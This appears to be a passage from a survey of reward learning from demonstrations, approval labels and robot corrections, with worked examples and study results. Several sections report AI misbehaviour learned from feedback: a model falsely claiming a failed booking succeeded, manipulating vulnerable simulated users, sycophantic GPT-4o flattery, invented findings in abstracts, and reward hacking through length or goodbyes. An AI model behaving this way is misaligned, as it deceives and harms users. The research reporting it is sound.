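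In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this with the Bradley–Terry loss. They pair each demonstration with the model's own response to the same prompt and count the demonstration as the better one, although nobody has compared the two. After two rounds on a set of dialogues, the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of picking the better response, rose from 55.9% for the starting model to 69.8%, but its accuracy on safety questions fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, about the level of guessing. The language model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, rose from 5.37 to 6.60. In a separate summarisation experiment, the demonstrations came from a larger model that had learned from human comparisons, so that result does not show that demonstrations can replace human comparisons.

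Two other papers test whether demonstrations can teach a model to reason. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains a critic that compares an expert's answer with the model's and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge that takes one answer at a time and estimates the probability that it came from the reference set, which becomes the model's reward. The references contain only final answers, so the model has to find the reasoning itself.

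| Study | Task | Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Learned reward | Reward from a program that checks answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Make 24 from four numbers | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Cai and colleagues | General mathematics (largest model) | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Bou and colleagues | Multiply four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Bou and colleagues | Reach a target number, in code | 44.9% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
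| Bou and colleagues | Work out a molecule's formula | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

The learned reward beat copying on four of the five tasks. On multiplication, for example, copying did worse because a model that copies bare answers gets no practice in working them out. Explicit reasoning may matter less on the chemistry task, where copying won easily. The narrow leads over the checking program mean little, since Bou and colleagues trained their own method for longer and the differences on multiplication and code are within the margin of error. The judge also has to be capable, since on the coding task a judge with 1.7 billion parameters reached only 71.8%, compared with 87.8% for one with 32 billion.

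Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn from complete reasoning traces. Their method beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and test when the best of three reward settings was chosen for each. It counts a trace from the model as good if its final answer matches the expert's, which is close to having a program check the answers. The results depended heavily on where the reward applied. On grade-school mathematics, one model scored 85.8% with a single reward at the end of each trace and 38.4% with a reward at every token, compared with 70.1% for fine-tuning. Using the learned reward to pick the best of 16 answers raised accuracy by as much as 17.4 points, but the largest gain was for the model that had dropped to 38.4%.

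A policy can exploit a learned reward that stays fixed. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, restrict the reward to eight measurable properties of a response, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length. GPT-5.1, rather than humans, wrote the demonstrations in their main experiment. Fine-tuning alone beat the original model in 79.0% of comparisons decided by an AI judge. Further training on the learned reward raised this to 85.8%, but only when the reward was refitted as the policy changed. With a frozen reward, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens and the win rate fell to 58.1%, because the reward model had learned to associate length with good demonstrations. Removing length from the list of properties worked nearly as well as refitting, with a win rate of 83.7%.

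Even after refitting, the reward still measures resemblance to the demonstrations. Bou and colleagues also trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only a title. Evaluators who had biomedical PhDs or were studying for them saw each generated abstract beside a real one and mistook the real one for the fake 55% of the time. The later abstracts supported their hypotheses with preliminary findings, although the model had no findings to report. An invented result can receive full reward if it reads like the results in funded proposals.

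### Clumsy demonstrators, teachers and impossible tasks

A low β can represent a demonstrator who makes random mistakes. With β = 0.25, one demonstration of the long way round raises the probability of A only to 0.40. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when β is low. A robot that follows the inferred reward function can also do better than the person who gave the demonstration. With β = 1, after a demonstration of clipping the corner, the long way still has the highest average reward under the posterior (0.75, against 0.51 for the corner). None of the three candidates makes the corner the best path, so the formula treats the demonstration as a small mistake.

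Lack of skill is harder to handle when it produces the same mistake every time. Suppose a person wants the robot to avoid the rug, but their clumsy steering always takes it straight across. Under the formula, each crossing counts as evidence that the person prefers speed. Two crossings raise the probability of B to 0.97, and more demonstrations raise it further. The action-based likelihood can help if the robot records the person's control inputs and has a model of how the controls drift, since it can then separate the person's choices from their effects.

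A teacher may choose a trajectory for what the robot will learn from it. A person with C in mind who is simply acting will halt or go the long way equally often. If they are teaching, they should halt, because the robot would then assign C a probability of 0.71, compared with 0.37 after a demonstration of L. A robot that knows it has a teacher can therefore treat L as stronger evidence for A than the formula implies. The choice rule can account for this if a demonstration grounds to the behaviour the robot would learn from it, much as a hand-written reward function grounds to the behaviour it produces in training. However, the designer then has to guess how the teacher thinks the robot learns.

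Some tasks are beyond any demonstrator, such as the backflip that Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot through comparisons. If the choice set contains every trajectory the robot could perform, a person's failed attempts count as evidence that they did not want a flip. The designer can avoid this by limiting the set to what the person could produce, but then the set contains no flips. Any given attempt is equally likely under two reward functions that differ only in how they score a completed flip, so no number of attempts can distinguish the two functions.

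## Approval labels and the standard they are judged against

An approval label is a person's verdict on one whole trajectory, given as a yes or no or as a grade on a short scale. The person doesn't have to perform the task to give one. Chatbot users give approval labels when they press thumbs up or thumbs down on a response.

Approval labels take little effort to give, but they don't specify what the person compared the trajectory with. Someone who disapproves of a robot walking across a rug may have wanted it to go around the rug or to stay where it was. A designer has to assume some standard to compute the likelihood of a label, and different assumptions can lead to different conclusions from the same label.

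### One verdict on a whole trajectory

A person giving an approval label sees only one trajectory and judges it against a standard they have in mind, whereas a person making a comparison sees two trajectories and judges them against each other.

An approval label is only evidence about the numerical reward, which is the quantity the machine should maximise. Someone who approves of two walks may still think one is far better.

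In much of the early work on training robots, a trainer praised or scolded single actions as the robot moved. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) contrasts three ways to interpret these signals. TAMER treats them as examples of the reward itself, policy shaping and SABL treat them as evidence about whether the action was the best one available, and COACH treats them as relative judgements. Praise for a single action shows the robot which step the person liked. When a label covers a whole walk, the robot needs labels on many different walks to work out, for example, that the person objects to it crossing the rug.

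### Treating the label as the reward

The simplest approach gives each label a number y, such as 1 for approval and −1 for disapproval, and fits the reward model to those numbers by regression:

loss(r̂) = Σ (y − r̂(τ))²

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* fits its ratings from 1 to 10 by minimising the squared difference between each label y and the reward r(τ). This amounts to assuming that the label equals the true reward plus Gaussian noise. If the noise has a variance of 1, the likelihood of a label is proportional to exp(−(y − r(τ))² / 2).

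Suppose the robot in the rug example goes the long way round (L) and the person approves, which is recorded as a label of 1. Candidate A (reach the goal and spare the rug) gives L a reward of 2, while B (reach the goal fast) and C (spare the rug, goal irrelevant) give it 0. All three differ from the label by 1, so they have the same likelihood and the label doesn't help the robot choose between them. The loss penalises A for scoring L too high, although the person couldn't express more approval than a yes. Counting a yes as 2 would favour A, but the feedback gives no reason to choose 2 over 1.

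Another problem is that treating approval of single actions as reward often led to "positive reward cycles" in earlier studies cited by MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. For example, a robot that gets praise for each step towards the goal, and no response when it steps back, can collect more praise by pacing back and forth than by arriving.

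### Approval relative to an expected trajectory

Jeon and colleagues call the literal interpretation naive, because studies have found that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. With approval grounded to the robot's trajectory τ_R and disapproval to the trajectory the person expected, τ_E, the choice rule gives

P(approve | r) = σ(β [r(τ_R) − r(τ_E)])

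This is the Bradley–Terry model, except that the robot may never see the second trajectory. Suppose the robot takes the short path over the rug (S) and the person disapproves. With equal priors and β = 1, the result depends on whether the person expected the robot to take the long way round (L) or to halt (H).

| Candidate | Likelihood if they expected L | Posterior | Likelihood if they expected H | Posterior |
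|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reach the goal and spare the rug | 0.881 | 0.468 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| B: reach the goal fast | 0.119 | 0.063 | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| C: spare the rug, goal irrelevant | 0.881 | 0.468 | 0.881 | 0.587 |

If the person expected L, disapproval has the same effect as preferring L to S in a comparison. If they expected H, it has the same effect as switching the robot off before it moves. A robot that considers both expectations equally likely can average the two likelihoods, which gives a posterior of 0.408 for A, 0.071 for B and 0.521 for C.

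When the robot does exactly what the person expected, the two rewards are equal, so the formula gives a 0.5 probability of approval under every reward function, and the label carries no information. This is strange because it implies that a user who expects a good answer from a chatbot and gets one would press thumbs up only half the time.

### Approval against a threshold

Another option is to assume that people approve of anything good enough. If ψ is the reward at which a person is equally likely to approve or disapprove, then with β = 1

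P(approve | r) = σ(r(τ) − ψ)

Suppose the person approves of L and the threshold is 1. Under A, L is one point above the threshold, so the likelihood is 0.731. Under B and C it is one point below, so the likelihood is 0.269. The table compares the resulting posterior with those from other assumptions about the same label.

| Assumed standard for approving L | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the label is the reward, with a yes counted as 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
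| The person expected S | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.468 |
| The person expected H | 0.468 | 0.266 | 0.266 |
| The person expected L | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A threshold of 1 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| A threshold of 1 or −1, equally likely | 0.457 | 0.271 | 0.271 |

The fixed threshold separates A from C. Comparing L with S could not do this, because the reward for reaching the goal cancels in that comparison. If a chair then blocks the long way, clipping the corner has an average reward of 0.58 under the posterior based on the fixed threshold, but only 0.06 under the one based on the comparison. Halting has a reward of 0 in both cases.

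This extra information depends on where each candidate's scale starts. Subtracting two points from all of A's scores would leave the robot's best behaviour under A unchanged, but L would then score 0 and the approval would no longer favour A. The designer therefore needs a reason to think that a reward of 1 means the same thing under every candidate. Treating the threshold as unknown is safer but weakens the evidence, as the last row of the table shows. The robot can narrow the threshold down as it collects more labels.

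The same idea extends to grades. Baur and colleagues use the ordered logit model, a standard tool for survey answers on a scale. The person perceives the trajectory's reward with some random error and reports the band it falls into. Cutpoints ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on separate the bands, and the probability of grade k is

P(grade k | r) = σ(ψₖ − r(τ)) − σ(ψₖ₋₁ − r(τ))

The lowest band extends down to minus infinity and the highest up to infinity. With only two grades, this is the threshold formula above.

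Suppose the grades are poor, fair and good, with cutpoints at −1 and 1, and the person grades L as fair. The likelihood of that grade is 0.22 under A and 0.46 under B and C, so it is evidence against A. Someone with A in mind would usually have graded L as good. The cutpoints can also be unevenly spaced. Regression assumes that going from three stars to four takes the same improvement as going from four to five, while the ordered logit model estimates the spacing from the data.

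### Standards that move with the learner

If the approval threshold is fixed, the same trajectory should get the same label later. MacGlashan and colleagues tested a version of this assumption for single steps. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal as fast as possible without crossing a patch of green squares. Each worker learned at the start that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw an example. Bad dogs walked through the green squares, alright dogs took a detour around them, and good dogs took the shortest route that avoided them.

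After every step, the worker rated the dog's action on a slider that ran from −50 (punishments such as scolding or a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog behaved as described for the first two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same detour. The researchers compared the workers' feedback on the first step of that round, a step that was the same for everyone.

| Earlier behaviour | Average feedback on the same step |
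|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The step received mild praise when it was an improvement and punishment otherwise. The difference between the "alright" and "good" groups was not statistically significant.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback follows the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour:

advantage = Q(s, a) − V(s)

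Here Q(s, a) is the average return when the learner takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, not the best possible one. V(s) is the average return from following the current policy throughout. As the learner adopts a good action, the action's advantage shrinks to zero, so a trainer should gradually stop praising it. Trainers in earlier studies did this, although they may have just been tired. A robot that treats praise as a fixed reward can misinterpret the lack of praise and unlearn what it was doing well.

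The same pattern in verdicts on whole trajectories would mislead a robot that assumes a fixed threshold. Suppose a person with A in mind is used to the robot taking the long way (L), and it clips the corner (M) instead. M is worth 1 and L is worth 2, so the person disapproves with probability 0.731. After a disapproval, a robot that assumes a threshold of 0 would raise the probability of C to 0.576 and conclude that the person probably doesn't care about the goal. If it knew that the person expected L, it would give A and C a probability of 0.422 each.

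The dog study is limited evidence for this because the workers judged single steps and the instructions drew their attention to the dog's past performance. People grading whole trajectories from many systems may have a steadier standard, or may not know how each system usually behaves.

### Learning from graded clips

*Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a reward model on grades for individual short video clips, without comparing clips with each other. Each grade has a band of predicted returns, and the model treats a grade as most likely when the clip's predicted return is in the middle of that band. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting several types of feedback, uses the same approach for grades such as good, average and bad.

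*Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains how the bands are set. The method first rescales the predicted returns in each batch so that the worst clip scores 0 and the best scores 1. It then sets the boundaries so that the number of clips in each band matches the number that people gave that grade. If people call 30 clips in a batch of 100 good, the top band covers the 30 highest predicted returns. The boundaries therefore adjust to strict and lenient graders, who don't have to define "good". However, the standard depends on which clips are in the batch, so an average clip can score near 1 if the others are weak.

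Later work criticises the loss function. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) objects that the loss treats grades as unrelated categories, although a grade of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1, and adds a regression term to restore the order. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) points out that the loss pulls all clips with the same grade towards the middle of the band. Training therefore does little to separate a barely good clip from an excellent one, and the learned reward gives little guidance to a robot that has already reached the top grade. The ordered logit model has neither problem, because its top band has no upper end and a higher reward always makes the top grade more likely.

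### Thumbs up and thumbs down for language models

Companies that run chatbots can collect yes-or-no verdicts far more easily than comparisons, because a user normally sees only one response to each prompt. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) train language models directly on these verdicts. Their method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, is named after the psychologists who developed prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and feel losses more strongly.

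Like direct preference optimization (DPO), KTO has no separate reward model. It gives each response an implied reward, which measures how much more likely the response has become since training began:

g(τ) = log [π(response | prompt) / π_ref(response | prompt)]

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. With a reference point z₀, the value of a response is

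- σ(β [g(τ) − z₀]) if the user liked it
- σ(β [z₀ − g(τ)]) if the user disliked it

Training raises the average value, so it pushes liked responses above z₀ and disliked ones below it. In this formula, β is a training setting that controls how quickly the value levels off.

In theory, z₀ is the average implied reward of the model's own responses. If training made all responses of some broad kind more likely, z₀ would rise too, and the liked responses would gain nothing relative to it. Computing this average is slow, so KTO estimates it by pairing each prompt with the response to a different prompt in the same batch. The standard in KTO therefore comes from the model, not from a measurement of what users expected.

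KTO also resembles human psychology less closely than its name suggests. In the original experiments on gambling, the typical person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. KTO weights them equally by default, and on most tests it did best when the total weight on liked examples equaled or slightly exceeded the total weight on disliked ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that a value function for gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text.

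KTO nevertheless worked well. In one experiment, its accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 53.5%, compared with 40.0% for DPO on the same data. Removing z₀ lowered KTO's accuracy to 49.5%. Keeping only one response per prompt, which halved the data and left no paired responses, lowered it to 50.0%. With a different model and dataset, the one-response version beat a baseline 63.1% of the time, while DPO beat it 60.0% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

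The researchers derived the approval labels in these experiments from comparisons instead of collecting real ones. They counted the preferred response as liked and the other as disliked, an assumption they call naive. The better of two responses can still be bad, so although the tests show that KTO can learn from unpaired labels, they don't show how it performs when users' standards shift.

### A threshold between liked and disliked

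*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) brings the training of language models closer to the threshold model. Its method, BCO, trains a classifier to predict whether users liked a response. The predicted probability that they liked it is σ(g(τ) − δ), where g here includes a scaling factor and δ is the threshold.

"Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment" (BCO) proves that the classifier's loss on a liked and a disliked response is always greater than the DPO loss on the same pair, so reducing the classifier's loss lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. The bound is tightest when δ is halfway between the two implied rewards. For example, if the liked response has an implied reward of 3 and the disliked response has 1, the DPO loss is 0.127. The classifier's loss is 1.36 with δ = 0 and 0.63 with δ = 2. Approval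 labels don't come in pairs in practice, so BCO sets δ halfway between the average implied rewards of liked and disliked responses, and updates it during training.

Jung and colleagues also address the problem that liked and disliked responses can come from different kinds of prompts. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most thumbs up will be on writing prompts and most thumbs down on coding prompts. The model could then learn to associate disapproval with code in general rather than with bad code. Their method, BCO, estimates how likely each prompt is to come from the liked set, and gives more weight to disliked responses whose prompts look typical of that set.

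On one of two comparison datasets, KTO achieved about half of DPO's improvement, while a version of BCO with the moving threshold did about as well as DPO overall. The original KTO paper reported stronger results for KTO, so the ranking of these methods seems to depend on the data and the model.

KTO and BCO also treat surprising labels differently. Suppose β is 1 and a user likes a response that is four points below the standard. KTO pushes the response's score up with a strength of 0.02, and BCO with a strength of 0.98. Ethayarajh and colleagues see a benefit in KTO's weaker push, because such a label may be a mistake, but they warn that it can also keep the model from learning from hard examples it needs. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), which trains models on the tastes of individual users, counts BCO's stronger push as an advantage. The better choice depends on how many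 of the surprising labels are errors.

Several later papers keep KTO's formula but apply it to new cases. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts it to diffusion language models. *Step-KTO* (2025) adds labels for the individual steps of a mathematical solution, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) adds labels for individual functions in a program. In both, automatic checks can supply the labels, so a fixed test of correctness replaces a person's standard.

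In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) change the reference point by regularly replacing the frozen copy with a recent version of the model, so that training measures each response against what the model could do a short time ago. They also limit how much each token can affect training, to mimic how people misjudge probabilities. With these changes, models trained on a fixed dataset matched models trained on their own fresh responses. Without them, the models trained on fresh responses won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often. The psychological explanation is less certain. Liu and colleagues assume that people misjudge the probability of text as they do the odds of a gamble, but their method also helped on mathematics problems, where correctness doesn't depend on anyone's perception.

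### Approval from real users

Meta tested approval labels with users of its chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a response would get a heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of responses got one, and they labelled every other response 0, even if the user had been satisfied.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. The team then trained new versions on a mixture of this reward and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

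| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users often gave hearts to close a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes when the conversation had just started. The version with the most hearts also scored 16% lower on the helpfulness reward. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones and tended to penalise justified refusals.

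Approval can also reward deception when users cannot see what the system did. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model with KTO on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users tended to disapprove when told about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would approve of this, even when they were only 2% of the total, while giving the others appropriate advice. The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment shows that training on such feedback can produce deception and manipulation, but it does not measure how common such feedback is among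 real people.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began to reverse it three days later because the updated model was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes involving fresher data and the use of memory from past conversations. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no figures for the effect of each change, so the case does not show that approval labels alone were responsible.

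Some expert testers had said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. But such trials also count thumbs up and thumbs down, so a model trained to win approval could do well in them for the same reason it became sycophantic. OpenAI had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A user can give encouraging advice a thumbs up immediately but may need weeks to find out whether it was good.

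## Local corrections to single actions

Unlike a thumbs down, a correction shows which part of a machine's output was wrong, because the person changes that part and leaves the rest alone. For example, someone might push a robot's arm away from a laptop or fix a sentence in a draft email.

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) distinguishes corrections from demonstrations by how much of the task the person controls. In a demonstration, the person guides a passive robot from start to finish. In a correction, the person briefly takes hold of a robot that is already doing the task. A stop also interrupts the robot, but the person doesn't show it a better way to continue. A complete rewrite of a machine's draft is better treated as a demonstration, because none of the machine's work remains.

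### From one push to a whole path

A push gives the robot one new position at one moment. Reward functions score whole trajectories, so the robot has to work out which path the push implies. Jeon and colleagues use the path that stays closest to the planned one while passing through the new position and keeping the same start and end. If τ_R is the planned path, T is its last time step and Δq is the change in the arm's position at time t, the robot has to

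minimise (τ − τ_R)ᵀ A (τ − τ_R)

subject to τ(0) = τ_R(0), τ(T) = τ_R(T) and τ(t) = τ_R(t) + Δq

The solution is

τ_C = τ_R + μA⁻¹[a, 0, …, Δq, …, 0, b]ᵀ

where a and b hold the two ends in place and μ scales the bend to match the push.

The matrix A sets how the robot measures the distance between two paths. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the closest path moves only the pushed point, so the arm would have to jump sideways and back. To avoid this, A links each point to its neighbours. One option is to add up the squared differences between the shifts of neighbouring points. Suppose a path has five points with fixed endpoints, and the person pushes the third point 4 cm to the side. Moving only that point gives a sum of 4² + 4² = 32. Shifting the five points by 0, 2, 4, 2 and 0 cm gives 4 × 2² = 16, the lowest possible sum, so the robot chooses these shifts. A version of A based on acceleration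 also rounds off the corner at the third point.

The robot then treats the bent path as the person's choice:

P(Δq | r) = exp(β r(τ_C)) / Σ exp(β r(τ′))

The sum runs over the bent paths τ′ that the person could have produced with other pushes at that moment, including no push. The formula assumes that the person wanted the whole bend, even though they moved the arm at only one point, perhaps just to avoid a glass.

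### Learning while the person pushes

The idea of learning a reward function from pushes in real time comes from *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017). Robots had usually treated a push as a disturbance. The arm gave way and then returned to its planned path, so a person who wanted a mug carried lower had to keep pushing until the task ended. Bajcsy and colleagues argue that people push on purpose, because the robot is pursuing the wrong objective.

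Their reward function is a weighted sum θ · Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) lists the total of each feature along the path and θ lists the weights. They also assume that people dislike effort, so a bigger bend needs a bigger gain to justify it:

P(τ_C | θ) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(τ_C) − λ‖τ_C − τ_R‖²)

To turn this into a probability, the robot would have to add up the same expression over every possible path. Bajcsy and colleagues replace that sum with an approximation around the planned path, which leaves

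P(τ_C | θ) ≈ exp(θ · [Φ(τ_C) − Φ(τ_R)] − λ‖τ_C − τ_R‖²)

They combine this with a bell-shaped prior of variance α around the robot's starting weights. The most probable weights after a push are then

θ_new = θ_old + α[Φ(τ_C) − Φ(τ_R)]

The robot changes each feature's weight in the same direction that the push changed the feature. If the planned path has three steps on a rug, the bent path has one, and the learning rate α is 0.1, the weight on rug steps falls by 0.2. The robot replans with the new weights while it is still moving, so it will also avoid a second rug further along. The learning rate is also the prior's variance, so the weights change more when the prior is less certain.

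The model started with a choice among all possible paths, but after the approximation, the robot's update compares only the bent path with the planned one. The effort term also drops out because it doesn't depend on the weights.

Ten people, all with technical backgrounds, tested the method on a robot arm carrying a cup. The arm tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table or passed it over a laptop. Each person corrected each fault twice with the learning robot and twice with one that gave way when pushed, then returned to its plan. People pushed the learning robot with less total force and for less time, and its paths were closer to the desired ones (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 and the other robot's at 1.7. They did not find the learning robot more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push it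 sometimes seemed "to fall into another mode".

The study's task was easier than most real uses. The researchers chose the objective and showed participants the path they wanted. The robot started with the two features that mattered and had only one weight to learn. The comparison robot didn't learn at all, so the results show that learning from pushes helps, but not that this update is the best way to learn from them.

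A simpler alternative is for the robot to follow the bent path without learning from it. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches in a simulation where a robot had to keep a cup away from a laptop. The learning robot avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. The robot that didn't learn needed more, because each push changed only the nearby part of its path.

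### Pushes that change too much

Someone who pushes a robot arm down towards a table may also tilt the cup it is holding. The update above would then change the weight on tilt, even though the person didn't mean to correct it. Losey and colleagues tried a rule that updates only the feature that the push changed most. In a simulation where a clumsy person tended to pull the cup towards their own body, this rule reduced the average number of time steps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56.

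The results were more mixed in a study with 12 people. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, the new rule produced weights closer to the true ones. When only the height was wrong, the rule better avoided unintended changes to the angle's weight but learned the height's weight less accurately. It made no significant difference to how long or how hard people pushed. The rule assumes people fix one thing at a time, so it learns about only one feature when a push deliberately changes two.

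### Replacing a single action

In many settings, the machine chooses from a short list of actions, and the person replaces one of them. No smooth bend is available when a robot on a grid turns left instead of going straight. The designer can instead judge the replacement by its Q-value, as for a single step of a demonstration:

P(a_h | s, r) = exp(β Q(s, a_h)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

Here a_h is the person's action. A Q-value depends on what happens after the action, so the designer has to assume how the robot will act from then on.

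Suppose the robot has reached the edge of the rug and is about to go straight on, which would commit it to the short path (S). The person turns it aside. From there it can still take the short path, clip the corner (M) or go the long way round (L), and the turn takes almost no time. The three candidates are again equally likely and β is 1.

| Candidate reward function | Likelihood of turning if the robot then acts as the person wants | Posterior | Likelihood of turning if the robot then returns to its plan | Posterior |
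|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reach the goal and spare the rug | 0.881 | 0.389 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| B: reach the goal fast | 0.500 | 0.221 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| C: spare the rug, goal irrelevant | 0.881 | 0.389 | 0.500 | 0.333 |

If the robot will act well after the turn, turning lets it take the long way, which is worth two points more than the short path under A and C. If the robot will return to its plan, it crosses the rug with or without the turn, so the turn has no purpose under any candidate and carries no information.

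Bajcsy and colleagues started from a formula of this kind. They assumed the robot would behave optimally after the push, as if it had already learned the true weights. A person who instead expects the robot to return to its plan may make a different correction, such as holding the arm until it has passed the rug. The researchers switched to whole paths because calculating Q-values for each set of weights would take too long while someone is holding the arm.

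*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also compares single actions by their Q-values, but for robot arms, whose movements vary continuously. The arm earns a reward only for completing the task, and a person can take over when it goes wrong. If the person rescues the attempt, ordinary training also gives credit to the bad actions that made the rescue necessary. The paper's method, PACT, assumes that the person's action at the moment of takeover should have a higher Q-value than the action the robot would have taken. If the current estimates rank the robot's action higher, PACT subtracts the difference from the training targets for the bad stretch before the takeover. A separate model identifies that stretch by detecting a drop in progress.

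On five real tasks, PACT achieved an average success rate of 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for a leading method that also uses human takeovers. The share of steps controlled by a person fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. These figures are for the whole method, which also trains the policy to imitate the person's action and avoid its own.

PACT's Q-values measure the return expected if the robot continues with its current policy, rather than acting optimally. Early in training, the right action can therefore have a low Q-value. For example, a person might grip a part at the right angle for a step that the robot can't yet do.

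### The options behind a correction

The evidence a correction provides depends on what else the person could have done, even when the resulting path is known. Suppose the robot plans to take the short path and the person moves it to the corner. If the person's only options were to leave the robot alone or move it to the corner, the correction counts against B, the candidate that values speed. If the person could also have moved it to the long way round, the same correction carries no information.

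| Assumed options | Likelihood of M under A, B and C | Posterior for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| S and M | 0.731, 0.269, 0.731 | 0.422, 0.155, 0.422 |
| S, M and L | 0.245, 0.245, 0.245 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| S, M and L, with a cost for effort | 0.452, 0.180, 0.452 | 0.417, 0.166, 0.417 |

With three options, the corner is the second-best choice under every candidate. Someone who wants to spare the rug should have pushed further, and someone who wants speed should not have pushed at all. These two mistakes are equally large under the formula.

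Effort explains stopping at the corner more naturally. In the last row, the penalty is half a point for pushing the robot to the corner and two points for pushing it all the way to the long path, in line with the squared distance in Bajcsy and colleagues' formula. A person with A in mind then has a good reason to stop halfway. The correction is again evidence against B, almost as strong as with two options. But the designer has to know how much people mind the effort, because a robot that underestimates it will learn too little from small pushes.

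None of these versions can distinguish A from C. Jeon and colleagues point out that if every bent path ends in the same place, a correction does not reveal the reward for getting there.

### Better, but not best

The formula for pushes assumes that the person tends to pick the best available change. But people may stop as soon as the robot's behaviour is acceptable, or fix the worst fault and ignore the others. A robot that treats the corrected path as the best possible one could learn to prefer the faults they left in.

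Jeon and colleagues describe a more cautious model, which they call improvement. Its choice set contains only the original trajectory and the corrected one:

P(τ_C | r) = σ(β [r(τ_C) − r(τ_R)])

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the person supplying one of the two trajectories. It is related to coactive learning, an older method in which the user returns a somewhat better version of the machine's proposal, though not necessarily the best one.

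The cautious model discards information if the person did choose carefully. Suppose a fourth candidate, D, makes the corner the best path, worth 2, and the short and long paths worth 0. With all three paths as options, a correction to the corner is 3.2 times as likely under D as under A. With only the corner and the short path as options, it is 1.2 times as likely, because the corner is worth more than the short path under both candidates. The right model depends on whether the person stopped at the corner because they liked it best or because it was good enough.

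*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) applies the cautious interpretation to 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. It assumes only that the corrected motion is better than what the robot was going to do. Wang and Fitzgerald's model scores the arm's behaviour relative to each possible goal, and they test whether those scores reveal the goal the person had in mind.

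Comparing the two motions at 30 matching points, rather than by their average value, reduced the model's error in inferring the goal from 0.703 to 0.073, on a scale where 0 is perfect. The model also had the true goals during training, so the corrections were not its only source of information.

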